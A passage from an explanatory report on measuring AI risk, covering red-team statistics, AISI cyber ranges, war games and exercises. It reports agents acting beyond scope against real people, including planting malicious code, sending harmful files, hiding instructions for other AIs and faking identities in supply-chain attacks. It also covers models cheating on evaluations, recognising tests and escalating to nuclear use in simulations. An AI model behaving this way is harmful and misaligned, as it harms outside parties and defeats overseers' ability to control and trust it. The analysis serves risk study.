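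The centre's newest result concerns even simpler systems called multilayer perceptrons, which are basic networks without the specialised components of a language model. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated a network's average output without running it on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about probabilities far below 1/N. With about as much computation as sampling N inputs, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%.

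These networks had random weights and no training, so they could not do anything useful. Training creates structure that the method ignores. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, whereas commercial language models have billions. The centre would consider it a major breakthrough just to match the accuracy of sampling on most of the larger *AlgZoo* models, including one with 432 parameters.

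### When deployment differs from the test

Every figure in this section depends on the queries that the researchers chose. Suppose a developer runs three million trials without a failure and claims a failure rate below one in a million. If one deployment query in 1,000 is of a kind the test left out, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of those, those queries alone add one failure per million deployment queries. Jones and colleagues did not study such differences between test and deployment queries, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt their queries and users find new applications. A small trial with real users would give more representative queries, but only for the uses that people had thought of by then.

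Estimating the failure probability from the network's structure does not remove this problem, because the analyst still has to specify the inputs. The Alignment Research Center describes a model that acts badly only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. If the testers can't produce the solution, they will not discover the behaviour, although the model may one day receive that solution as input.

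Extrapolation also requires the tail of the distribution to keep its shape beyond the range of the test. If one query in a million contains a jailbreak that works 90% of the time, and all other queries follow the smooth pattern, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of including the jailbreak. The ten highest scores will nearly always come from ordinary queries, so the line through them won't account for the jailbreak. Retraining the model doesn't necessarily help. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which tries to make an agent's worst results easier to forecast, points out that safety training can lower every risk score by the same factor and leave the shape of the tail unchanged. A forecast may then still underestimate the worst case.

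The model must also behave in use as it did in the test, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test. Even if it can't, the surrounding software can change the failure rate. OpenAI's product software made attacks much rarer when the company repeated the Hugging Face test, but a customer could make failures more common by giving an agent access that the testers never allowed.

### One step of a pathway

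A harmful answer is usually only a small step toward harm. Some of the questions that Angell and colleagues used are about fake reviews of a rival bar, and Jones and colleagues often measured only the probability of a single word. Even an answer about a chemical weapon leads to a catastrophe only if the person who asked can understand it, obtain the materials, make the weapon and use it before anyone intervenes. The experiments measured none of those steps, and taking more samples from the model would not help estimate their probabilities.

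How much the failure rate matters depends on who is asking. If people come across bad answers by accident, the number of bad answers grows in proportion to the rate. A determined attacker can keep asking. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 5,000 independent attempts succeeds is over 99%. If the developer blocks the account after ten suspicious queries, the probability falls to about 1% without any change to the model.

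An agent's bad output can be an action that takes effect before any human reads it, and a long task gives the agent many chances to go wrong. Forecasts based on single replies do not cover this case, although the breaches of 2026 resembled it more than they resembled a model answering a question about chemistry.

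## Red-team tests and controlled trials

Researchers can sample thousands of single replies from a model, but one attempt at a long task may take an agent many hours. Red-team tests of agents therefore often include only ten or twenty attempts. Even with more attempts, the success rate applies only to the conditions the testers set.

### What a success rate is conditional on

A red-team test estimates this probability:

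**P(success | an attempt, the tester's skill and tools, the budget, the safeguards, the target)**

The testers order the attempt themselves, so the rate does not show how often anyone would attack in the real world.

Commercial models have safeguards such as classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests. Evaluators often switch these off to find out the most a model can do, so the success rate they measure applies only to people who have already got past the safeguards. If 5% of attackers got past them and 30% of that group succeeded, the rate for all attackers would be 1.5%. The 5% could change suddenly. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a jailbreak could reuse it until the developer blocked it.

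A low token limit can make a test underestimate what a model can do. In one set of cyber tasks, AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare results over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit. Without it, the model always solved the sixth too, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

The rule for ending a test also affects the estimated success rate. Suppose an attack works one time in ten and each tester stops at the first success. Some testers succeed at once and report a rate of 100%, while others need 20 attempts and report 5%. The reported rates average about 26%, although the true rate is 10%. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends a test when the estimate is precise or stable enough, rather than at the first success. It could still stop too early if the first few runs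 happened to agree.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI tests models on longer attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In a range called The Last Ones, taking over the company network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the model later finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

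| Range | Model | Finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Results from ten attempts can vary widely by chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes would still occur about 37% of the time. AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones also changed, from 2 of 10 in its original evaluation to 3 of 10 in a later post. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported the original figure.

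A small improvement in reliability at each step can turn a model that usually fails to finish a long chain into one that usually succeeds. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of them to finish 30% of its attempts, and at 98.4% to finish 60%.

The Last Ones was easier than many real targets. The model started with access to the network, nobody defended the network, and there was no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

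AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The count excludes one GPT-6 Astra run because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

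These runs also differed from a real attack. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was there to respond, although the network's machines ran automated protection. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The rate of 12 out of 12 therefore applies to a starting position that AISI had not intended. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that failed assumptions may invalidate an entire safety assessment, and that evaluators often do not document their assumptions. AISI did document the changed starting position, so readers can take it into account when interpreting the result.

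Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

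### Why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety

One genuine success shows that a step is possible under the conditions of the test. A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, but it may also mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time, or that the model got stuck on something unrelated.

Mythos Preview got stuck in this way in April on Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

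Different evaluators can also reach different results with the same model. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. By December, the model had taken over AISI's hardened network 11 times. Both findings can be correct because the targets were different, but the December result shows that the September finding was not a general limit on the model's abilities.

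Bayes' rule shows how much an analyst should lower their estimate of a model's abilities when testers fail to make an attack work. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the model can carry out the attack. If the testers would succeed 95% of the time when the model has this ability, their failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If they would succeed only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 41%. A clean result from a weak test is therefore barely worth reporting without evidence of how good the testers are. One way to get that evidence is to give them a model with a known hidden ability and see whether they find it.

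### From a success rate to a yearly figure

Jackson and colleagues describe a cybersecurity framework, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, that divides risk into the frequency of attacks, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss. Red-team tests mainly help estimate vulnerability. To estimate successful attacks per year, an analyst also needs to know how many people will try, how many can get a capable model without working safeguards, and what they will attack.

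In this invented example, two analysts accept the 30% success rate on The Last Ones but make different assumptions about attackers:

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share with a capable model and no working safeguards | 5% | 50% |
| Share that start inside a network as weak as the simulated one | 10% | 50% |
| Success rate from the test | 30% | 30% |
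| Networks taken over per year | 0.015 | 75 |

Their results differ by a factor of 5,000, while the ends of the test's 95% interval, 7% and 65%, differ by only about a factor of ten. Neither result can be read as a probability of catastrophe, because taking over one company's network would rarely kill anyone or cause $1 billion in damage.

Interpreting a failed test requires the same information about attackers. If a model fails in all ten attempts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its success rate is still 26%. At that rate, 100 similar attempts a year would produce an average of 26 successes.

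The number of attackers may depend on the success rate. Jackson and colleagues note that the older frameworks assume human attackers whose characteristics are fairly stable. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. If people without the skill to break into a network could buy an attempt at that price, more of them might try. An analyst who updated the success rate but kept last year's number of attackers would then underestimate the risk.

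### A randomised trial with novices

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. That question is central to biological weapons, because a person would have to carry out the laboratory work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

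A randomised trial measured one step of this pathway directly by assigning 153 novices to work in a biology laboratory with either AI or the internet only. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. With groups of nearly equal size, these percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76.

This trial is more informative than an ordinary red-team test because it had a comparison group. About one novice in 19 completed the sequence with a model's help, and the comparison group did about as well without one. If the organisers had tested only the people with AI, they would have had only the first result, which sounds alarming.

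But nine successes are too few to show that AI makes no difference. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. AI could have cut the completion rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripled it. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%.

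The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it cannot rule out a larger effect from newer ones. The participants already had a laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to get access to one. An attacker might also persist for longer than a volunteer or have relevant training. The trial therefore estimates the probability that one kind of person would complete a single step, but not how many people would attempt it or what would happen afterwards.

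### Unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

Some tests measure what an agent does without being asked. AISI measured this by accident in July 2026, in a test meant to compare two cyber ranges. It ran seven models 122 times in total. The models had internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' cyber classifiers were switched off. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped the test within about an hour.

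In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The most serious action was the attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. An agent also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate and 95% interval |
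|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (10–36%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.1–15%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0–8%) |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% (4–15%) |

The overall rate of 8% depends on the mix of models. If AISI had used only Mythos 5, the rate would have been about 21%.

The intervals are also too narrow because they assume the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. AISI counted 19 separate actions but traced most of them to a single sustained effort by one agent.

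The set-up made such behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted scope. But in others, the agent acted this way even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. OpenAI points out that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. According to AISI, however, the instructions did not specifically prohibit using the open internet or manipulating people.

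Many agents in ordinary use have internet access, but few are working on a hard hacking challenge with their cyber classifiers switched off. An analyst could apply the 8% rate to similar evaluations if evaluators kept the same set-up. AISI has since decided to tighten its network controls and monitor such tests as they run, so the rate may not apply even to its own future tests.

### The supply-chain test

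After the July incident, AISI designed a simulation to test whether other models would behave similarly. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The two non-zero percentages would fit, for example, 48 runs per model, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The 95% intervals would then be 17–44% and 1–17%, which just touch.

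The simulation had no internet connection, and AISI had again switched off the classifiers. It also gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. The model then proposed the attack, wrote the malicious code and created fake identities to support it. The simulated reviewer was fooled and approved the code. In the real case in July, the human maintainer refused it. The rate of completed attacks therefore combines two probabilities:

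**P(completed attack) = P(agent attempts it) × P(the other barriers fail)**

If the simulated reviewer were stricter, the rate would fall, although the agent would be just as willing to attack.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI later rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally completed an attack.

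OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI ran a simulation based on 54,218 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI found 34 serious problems with GPT-6 Astra (about one in 1,600 tasks) and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol (about one in 740), and concluded that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope.

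Both results may be right. Astra may be more careful in everyday coding but more likely to complete an attack after repeated failures at a difficult hacking task. Which model is safer would then depend on how often each situation arises.

### When a model recognises a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The clues that reveal a test may be hard to remove. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of the human operators, and when some of the institute's research had taken place.

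A model that recognizes a capability test can lower its score by deliberately performing badly. Recognizing the test cannot give the model a skill it lacks, but a model that looks for weaknesses in the test can raise its score by cheating. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to read the record of a run before they count it as a success.

A test of behaviour can understate the risk if the model behaves well because it expects to be watched, or overstate it if the model does something harmful because it believes that nothing is real. In one of the Anthropic breaches, Mythos 5 published its malicious package after deciding that its environment was staged. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model in the institute's July incident recognised that it was acting against real people.

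The size of the possible bias depends on r, the share of runs in which the model recognises the test:

**measured rate = r × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not)**

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of test runs and recognises half of the runs as tests. Its rate of misbehaviour in the other half could be anywhere from zero, if it misbehaves only when it recognises a test, to 10%, if it never misbehaves when it recognises one. If it recognises 90% of the runs, the range widens to between 0% and 50%. More runs would not narrow this range, because it does not come from chance variation between runs.

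Researchers can compare runs where the model mentions being tested with runs where it does not, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Real incidents provide another check. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its supply-chain test, but thought, partly because of earlier incidents, that the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

A test that finds no misbehaviour is also weaker evidence of safety if the model refuses to take part. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to engage with the research. A model that openly refuses has little opportunity for secret sabotage, so runs that end in refusal should count for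 less in the denominator of the sabotage rate.

### Which results become public

Readers are more likely to hear of a test when a model does something striking. Suppose 50 teams each run the same model 100 times, and it misbehaves in 1% of runs. If only the teams that see at least three failures publish, about four will do so, and their average reported rate will be 3.3%. Each report is accurate, but together they suggest a failure rate about three times the true one.

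The 122 runs have a similar selection effect, because AISI published the count after its staff noticed something wrong. If nine other tests of the same size and design had passed without incident, the combined rate would be 10 in 1,220, or 0.8%. AISI has begun auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which would help show how unusual the July test was. The supply-chain test was selective in another way, because AISI designed it around a failure that had already occurred. AISI's researchers said that the problem of finding failures with no precedent in earlier models remains unsolved.

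Developers have the opposite incentive when they promote a model. Socket, a software security company, points out that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra left out the independent findings about simulated supply-chain attacks, although the longer system card included them. OpenAI also acknowledges in the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

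Evaluators could reduce both biases by registering each test in advance, including the number of attempts and the definition of a failure, and publishing every result. Medical researchers register clinical trials this way. A public register of AI tests would need to keep some details confidential, such as the exact tasks, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass the tests.

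## War games, tabletop exercises and drills

Most red-team tests of AI systems leave out the people who would have to respond to an attack, whereas exercises focus on them.

### How an exercise works

Organisers write a scenario, usually one in which something has already gone wrong, and give each participant a role. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through what they would do. In a war game, opposing teams choose their moves, and a control team works out the consequences and presents the next situation. In a drill or functional exercise, people carry out part of the response, such as calling the duty officer or requesting supplies.

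The US Department of Health and Human Services combined several of these formats in Crimson Contagion, a 2019 rehearsal for pandemic influenza. Slides from the City of Chicago (2019) list a tabletop exercise for the department's staff in January, another for Chicago and Illinois in April, and a seminar for federal agencies and participating states in May. A four-day functional exercise followed in August.

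Organisers record the moves and hold a debrief in which the players explain their reasons. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) consider the debrief essential. They argue that when a game is played only once or twice, much of its value comes from learning how and why the players reached their decisions.

"Failure" has no standard meaning in these exercises. Evaluators of a pandemic exercise record what the participants could not do. Researchers who study nuclear war games usually record whether anyone used a nuclear weapon. Some traditional games stop once someone does, so they provide no evidence about whether the war would have spread. An analyst who wants a failure rate should define failure before the first game. Otherwise, a team that contains an attack after six hours could count as either a success or a failure.

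### Nuclear war games

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of 26 Cold War games, played between 1958 and 1972, to study why senior American officials held back from nuclear attacks in the games. According to the summary by Ludvik (2019) in *Article Review 120*, players cited fear of retaliation in 12 games, doubts about the weapons' military usefulness in nine, worries about reputation in eight, and ethical objections in only three. The organisers of one game tried to make small nuclear weapons look attractive and low-risk, but players still did not see how using them would deter further attacks.

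These choices are useful evidence because the players resembled real decision-makers, and some had made such decisions themselves. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, took part in both war games and real crises. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that the crisis showed how realistic the strategist Thomas Schelling's games had been.

The share of games without nuclear use depends on the scenarios, so it is not the probability of restraint in a real crisis. Ludvik points out that Pauly's online appendix describes one scenario only as the "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia, in which NATO did not intervene, the players' restraint is unsurprising.

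Results also depend on who plays. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes games in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while social scientists showed restraint. Pauly found that senior officials were much more cautious than Stanford students who played similar games in the 1960s.

Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder, but officials may play cautiously because colleagues are watching. Without real nuclear crises that ended in war to compare with, researchers cannot measure the combined effect of these pressures and correct for it.

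Running more games makes the result more precise but does not solve these problems. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, analysed 425 games of SIGNAL, an online war game for three players, two of whom have nuclear weapons, to learn whether adding weapons with smaller or more specialised effects makes nuclear use more likely. Their regression implies that a player used a nuclear weapon in about 73% of games, with or without these weapons.

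The rules explain some of that, because players knew that the game would end after five rounds and that nobody could retaliate for an attack in the last one. Without the final round, the figure falls to about 61% in games with only high-yield weapons and 66% in games with the extra ones. With 425 games, the margin of error on the 73% is about four percentage points, but it describes players who were recruited partly through an online labour marketplace and were competing for points on an imaginary map.

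*Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, describes a more realistic game about a Chinese invasion, run 15 times, with a less precise result. *China, US Could Go to Nuclear War Over Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* (Fang, 2024) reports that eight of the 15 runs led to nuclear use. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that three ended in mutual annihilation and that the American team used nuclear weapons first in only one.

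Players used nuclear weapons in eight of the 15 games, or 53%, with a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 79%. This estimates the probability of nuclear use given an invasion, because the organisers started every game with one. The rules also limit the possible results. An earlier version of the game did not allow nuclear weapons, so its rate of nuclear use had to be zero.

*Politically unthinkable*, an article on Cold War scenarios, asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but have not been used in practice since 1945. It argues that designers should include the political difficulties of using nuclear weapons, which are visible in real crises. If scenarios leave out obstacles that would restrain a real leader, their rates of nuclear use will be too high.

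### Pandemic exercises and COVID-19

Pandemic exercises offer a rare chance to compare a rehearsal with a real disaster. Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British exercise for pandemic influenza, took place in October 2016. More than 950 people from central government, the health service and local emergency groups took part, according to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017).

The evaluators thought Britain's command structures were a sound basis for a response but its plans and capability were insufficient, according to a report published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The London Economic reported that Cygnus had found that joint tactical plans were lacking, local services could not meet demand, and social care might not be able to provide the support expected of it. By early May 2020, just over 30,000 people in Britain had died after testing positive for the coronavirus.

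The Crimson Contagion exercise simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China and was spread by international tourists. In the scenario, officials declared a pandemic 47 days after the first outbreak, and by then they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, according to HuffPost. Government Technology cites a draft report that described widespread confusion among federal participants. States also had trouble requesting federal supplies because there was no standard, well-understood procedure, according to the encyclopedia entry *Crimson Contagion*.

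*Biodefense* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, concluded that exercises and the response to COVID-19 had both revealed ways to strengthen preparedness.

The two exercises did resemble the pandemic, but this is weaker evidence of predictive value than it looks. Weak coordination and overstretched services are likely in almost any large emergency, so naming them in advance takes little foresight. Journalists also returned to these two exercises after the pandemic had begun, because they resembled it. If an exercise report lists 50 weaknesses and 20 of them matter in the real event, a newspaper will describe the 20, and readers will overestimate the report's accuracy. A fair test would have to score all 50, along with the problems the report missed.

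Cygnus was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). The exercise therefore left out an important part of the response, which included the decision in March 2020 to order people to stay at home.

An accurate warning can also appear wrong if people act on it, because fixing the weakness should prevent the predicted failure. British ministers said they had accepted all 22 recommendations from Cygnus, and that a draft influenza bill prepared afterwards became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. According to NHS Providers' *Covid-19 Public Inquiry Module 1 Week 1*, the British Medical Association and others told the inquiry that the government had failed to implement recommendations from exercises including Cygnus. The inquiry also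 heard that the government had kept the lessons secret from local authorities, which would have had to act on many of them, The MJ reported.

The United States hardly had time to act on the lessons of its exercise. The final report, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January 2020, when the coronavirus was already spreading.

Neither exercise estimated how likely a pandemic was. Both began with one.

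### Exercises about AI

The same is true of exercises about AI disasters. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) discusses Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018 in which participants explore how advanced AI might develop. To draw lessons from the game, an elicitation expert asked its three senior facilitators what policymakers need to know about the next ten years of AI and how running the game had changed their own views.

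The lessons therefore depend on the judgement of three people who know the game very well. One of the game's stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its designers had a reason to make those risks prominent. If half of all games ended in disaster, that share would partly reflect how dangerous the designers had made the technology.

Drills inside AI companies could provide evidence that is easier to count, because they can test one barrier at a time. For example, OpenAI could test its new rule on pausing activity after a severe alert by sending staff a realistic alert on an ordinary night and seeing whether anyone pauses the run.

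If a company held one such drill a month for three years and staff responded correctly all 36 times, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate would be about 8%. This bound would apply only to alerts like those in the drills, and only if staff could not tell a drill from an emergency. Tests of AI models have the same problem when the models can tell they are being tested.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

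Researchers have also replaced the human players with language models. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented countries, occasionally to the point of using nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

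In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play rival leaders of nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one.

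| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones for targets such as the enemy's homeland. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of a game against itself, so GPT-5.2's 14% is two cases. In both, the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

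GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This suggests that a safety test without time pressure could be very misleading. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the effect of the rest of the story. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities, including one described as unpredictable, so some of the erratic play may have come from the role.

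In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a simpler test. They wrote 76 scenarios about escalation and asked each model to recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to nuclear use. They varied the country that the model was advising, added sentences to some versions, and asked every question five times.

The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers. They recommended either threatening or using them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model. Averaged across models, this combined rate was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by up to 8 percentage points. Some differences between countries may reflect real policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens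 early nuclear use to deter conventional attacks.

The answers also varied between runs, which an analyst who asked each question only once would miss. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The rates in the two studies may differ partly because Payne's is per game and the benchmark's is per recommendation. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. According to Panda and Reddie, 95% of Payne's games included tactical nuclear use, so the number of decisions cannot explain the whole difference. His models also faced an opponent and could win or lose, while those in the benchmark gave a single recommendation.

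Panda and Reddie object to treating games between language models as evidence about human leaders, and argue that Payne's results are evidence about the models. They suggest that models escalate partly because the published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down.

Such evidence could still matter for an event tree in which a government relies on a model's advice. It bears on the step where the model recommends escalation. In the next step, a human leader accepts the recommendation, and neither study measured how often leaders would do so. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The measured rate of escalation also depends on the answer options. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it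 19% of the time, often to combine the listed actions or attach conditions to them.

### What seven failures in ten games mean

Suppose researchers run ten games in which AI agents have already gained lasting access to a company that supplies software to hospitals. In seven, the agents disrupt patient care before the responders remove them. This 70% failure rate comes from games that assume the agents already have access, so it isn't the overall chance of disaster, though a newspaper might report it that way.

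The 70% is an estimate of one conditional probability, the chance that responders fail given that agents have this kind of access. In the invented event tree from the start of this report, agents gained lasting access 0.2 times a year. If every such case resembled the game, and a failed response led to a catastrophe with probability r, the yearly rate would be:

**0.2 × 0.7 × r = 0.14r**

The games provide no evidence about the 0.2 and hardly any about r. If agents never gained lasting access, the rate of catastrophe on this pathway would be zero, however badly the responders played.

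Even the 70% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93% if the games are independent. But games that share a scenario are not independent evidence about other scenarios. Suppose that in half of all plausible scenarios nobody has the authority to shut the system down, and responders fail 90% of the time. In the other half, somebody has that authority, and responders fail 10% of the time. The average failure rate is 50%, but ten games of a single scenario will usually produce about nine failures or about one.

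Statisticians can express the loss of information as an equivalent number of independent games:

**equivalent independent games = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

Here n is the number of games and ρ is the correlation between the results of two games with the same scenario. In this example ρ is 0.64, so ten games provide about as much information as one and a half independent games. Ten games with ten different, randomly chosen scenarios would count as ten independent games. But designers choose scenarios because they are interesting or alarming, so even different scenarios may not represent the crises most likely to happen.

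Adding players does not solve the problem either, because players in the same game influence one another and share its outcome. This holds even for games as large as those described in CFR's *What War Games Tell Us*, which the US Naval War College ran with 150 to 200 experts and senior leaders.

Language models make it easy to repeat an exercise many times, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The Heritage Foundation had GPT-5.1 control both sides of one scenario for 100 runs. The researchers varied assumptions such as the unity of alliances and leaders' appetite for risk, but every run used the same model and the same basic scenario. Jensen and colleagues had about 380,000 responses across all their nuclear-policy topics, but avoided this mistake by treating each scenario, rather than each response, as the unit of analysis.

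### Finding missing steps

A few games can reveal a problem, even if they are far too few to measure how common it is. If a weakness appears in 30% of games, there is an 83% chance of seeing it at least once in five independent games. A single game in which nobody knows how to reach the cloud provider at night shows that the event tree needs a step for contacting the provider. The organisers can then fix the problem or test that step in repeated drills.

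Exercises can also show that two barriers depend on the same thing. For example, an AI company may plan for its security team to stop a rogue agent and its communications team to warn outside organisations. If both teams use a messaging system that the agent can read or disable, the plan has a common cause of failure.

Analysts can look for such weaknesses without a game by running a "pre-mortem", in which they assume that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to explain how it could have happened. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center did this in 2026 for a hypothetical AI-assisted terrorist attack. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, co-author Stephen Casper gives casualty and damage thresholds that closely match those in California's law, but the pre-mortem covers only terrorism.

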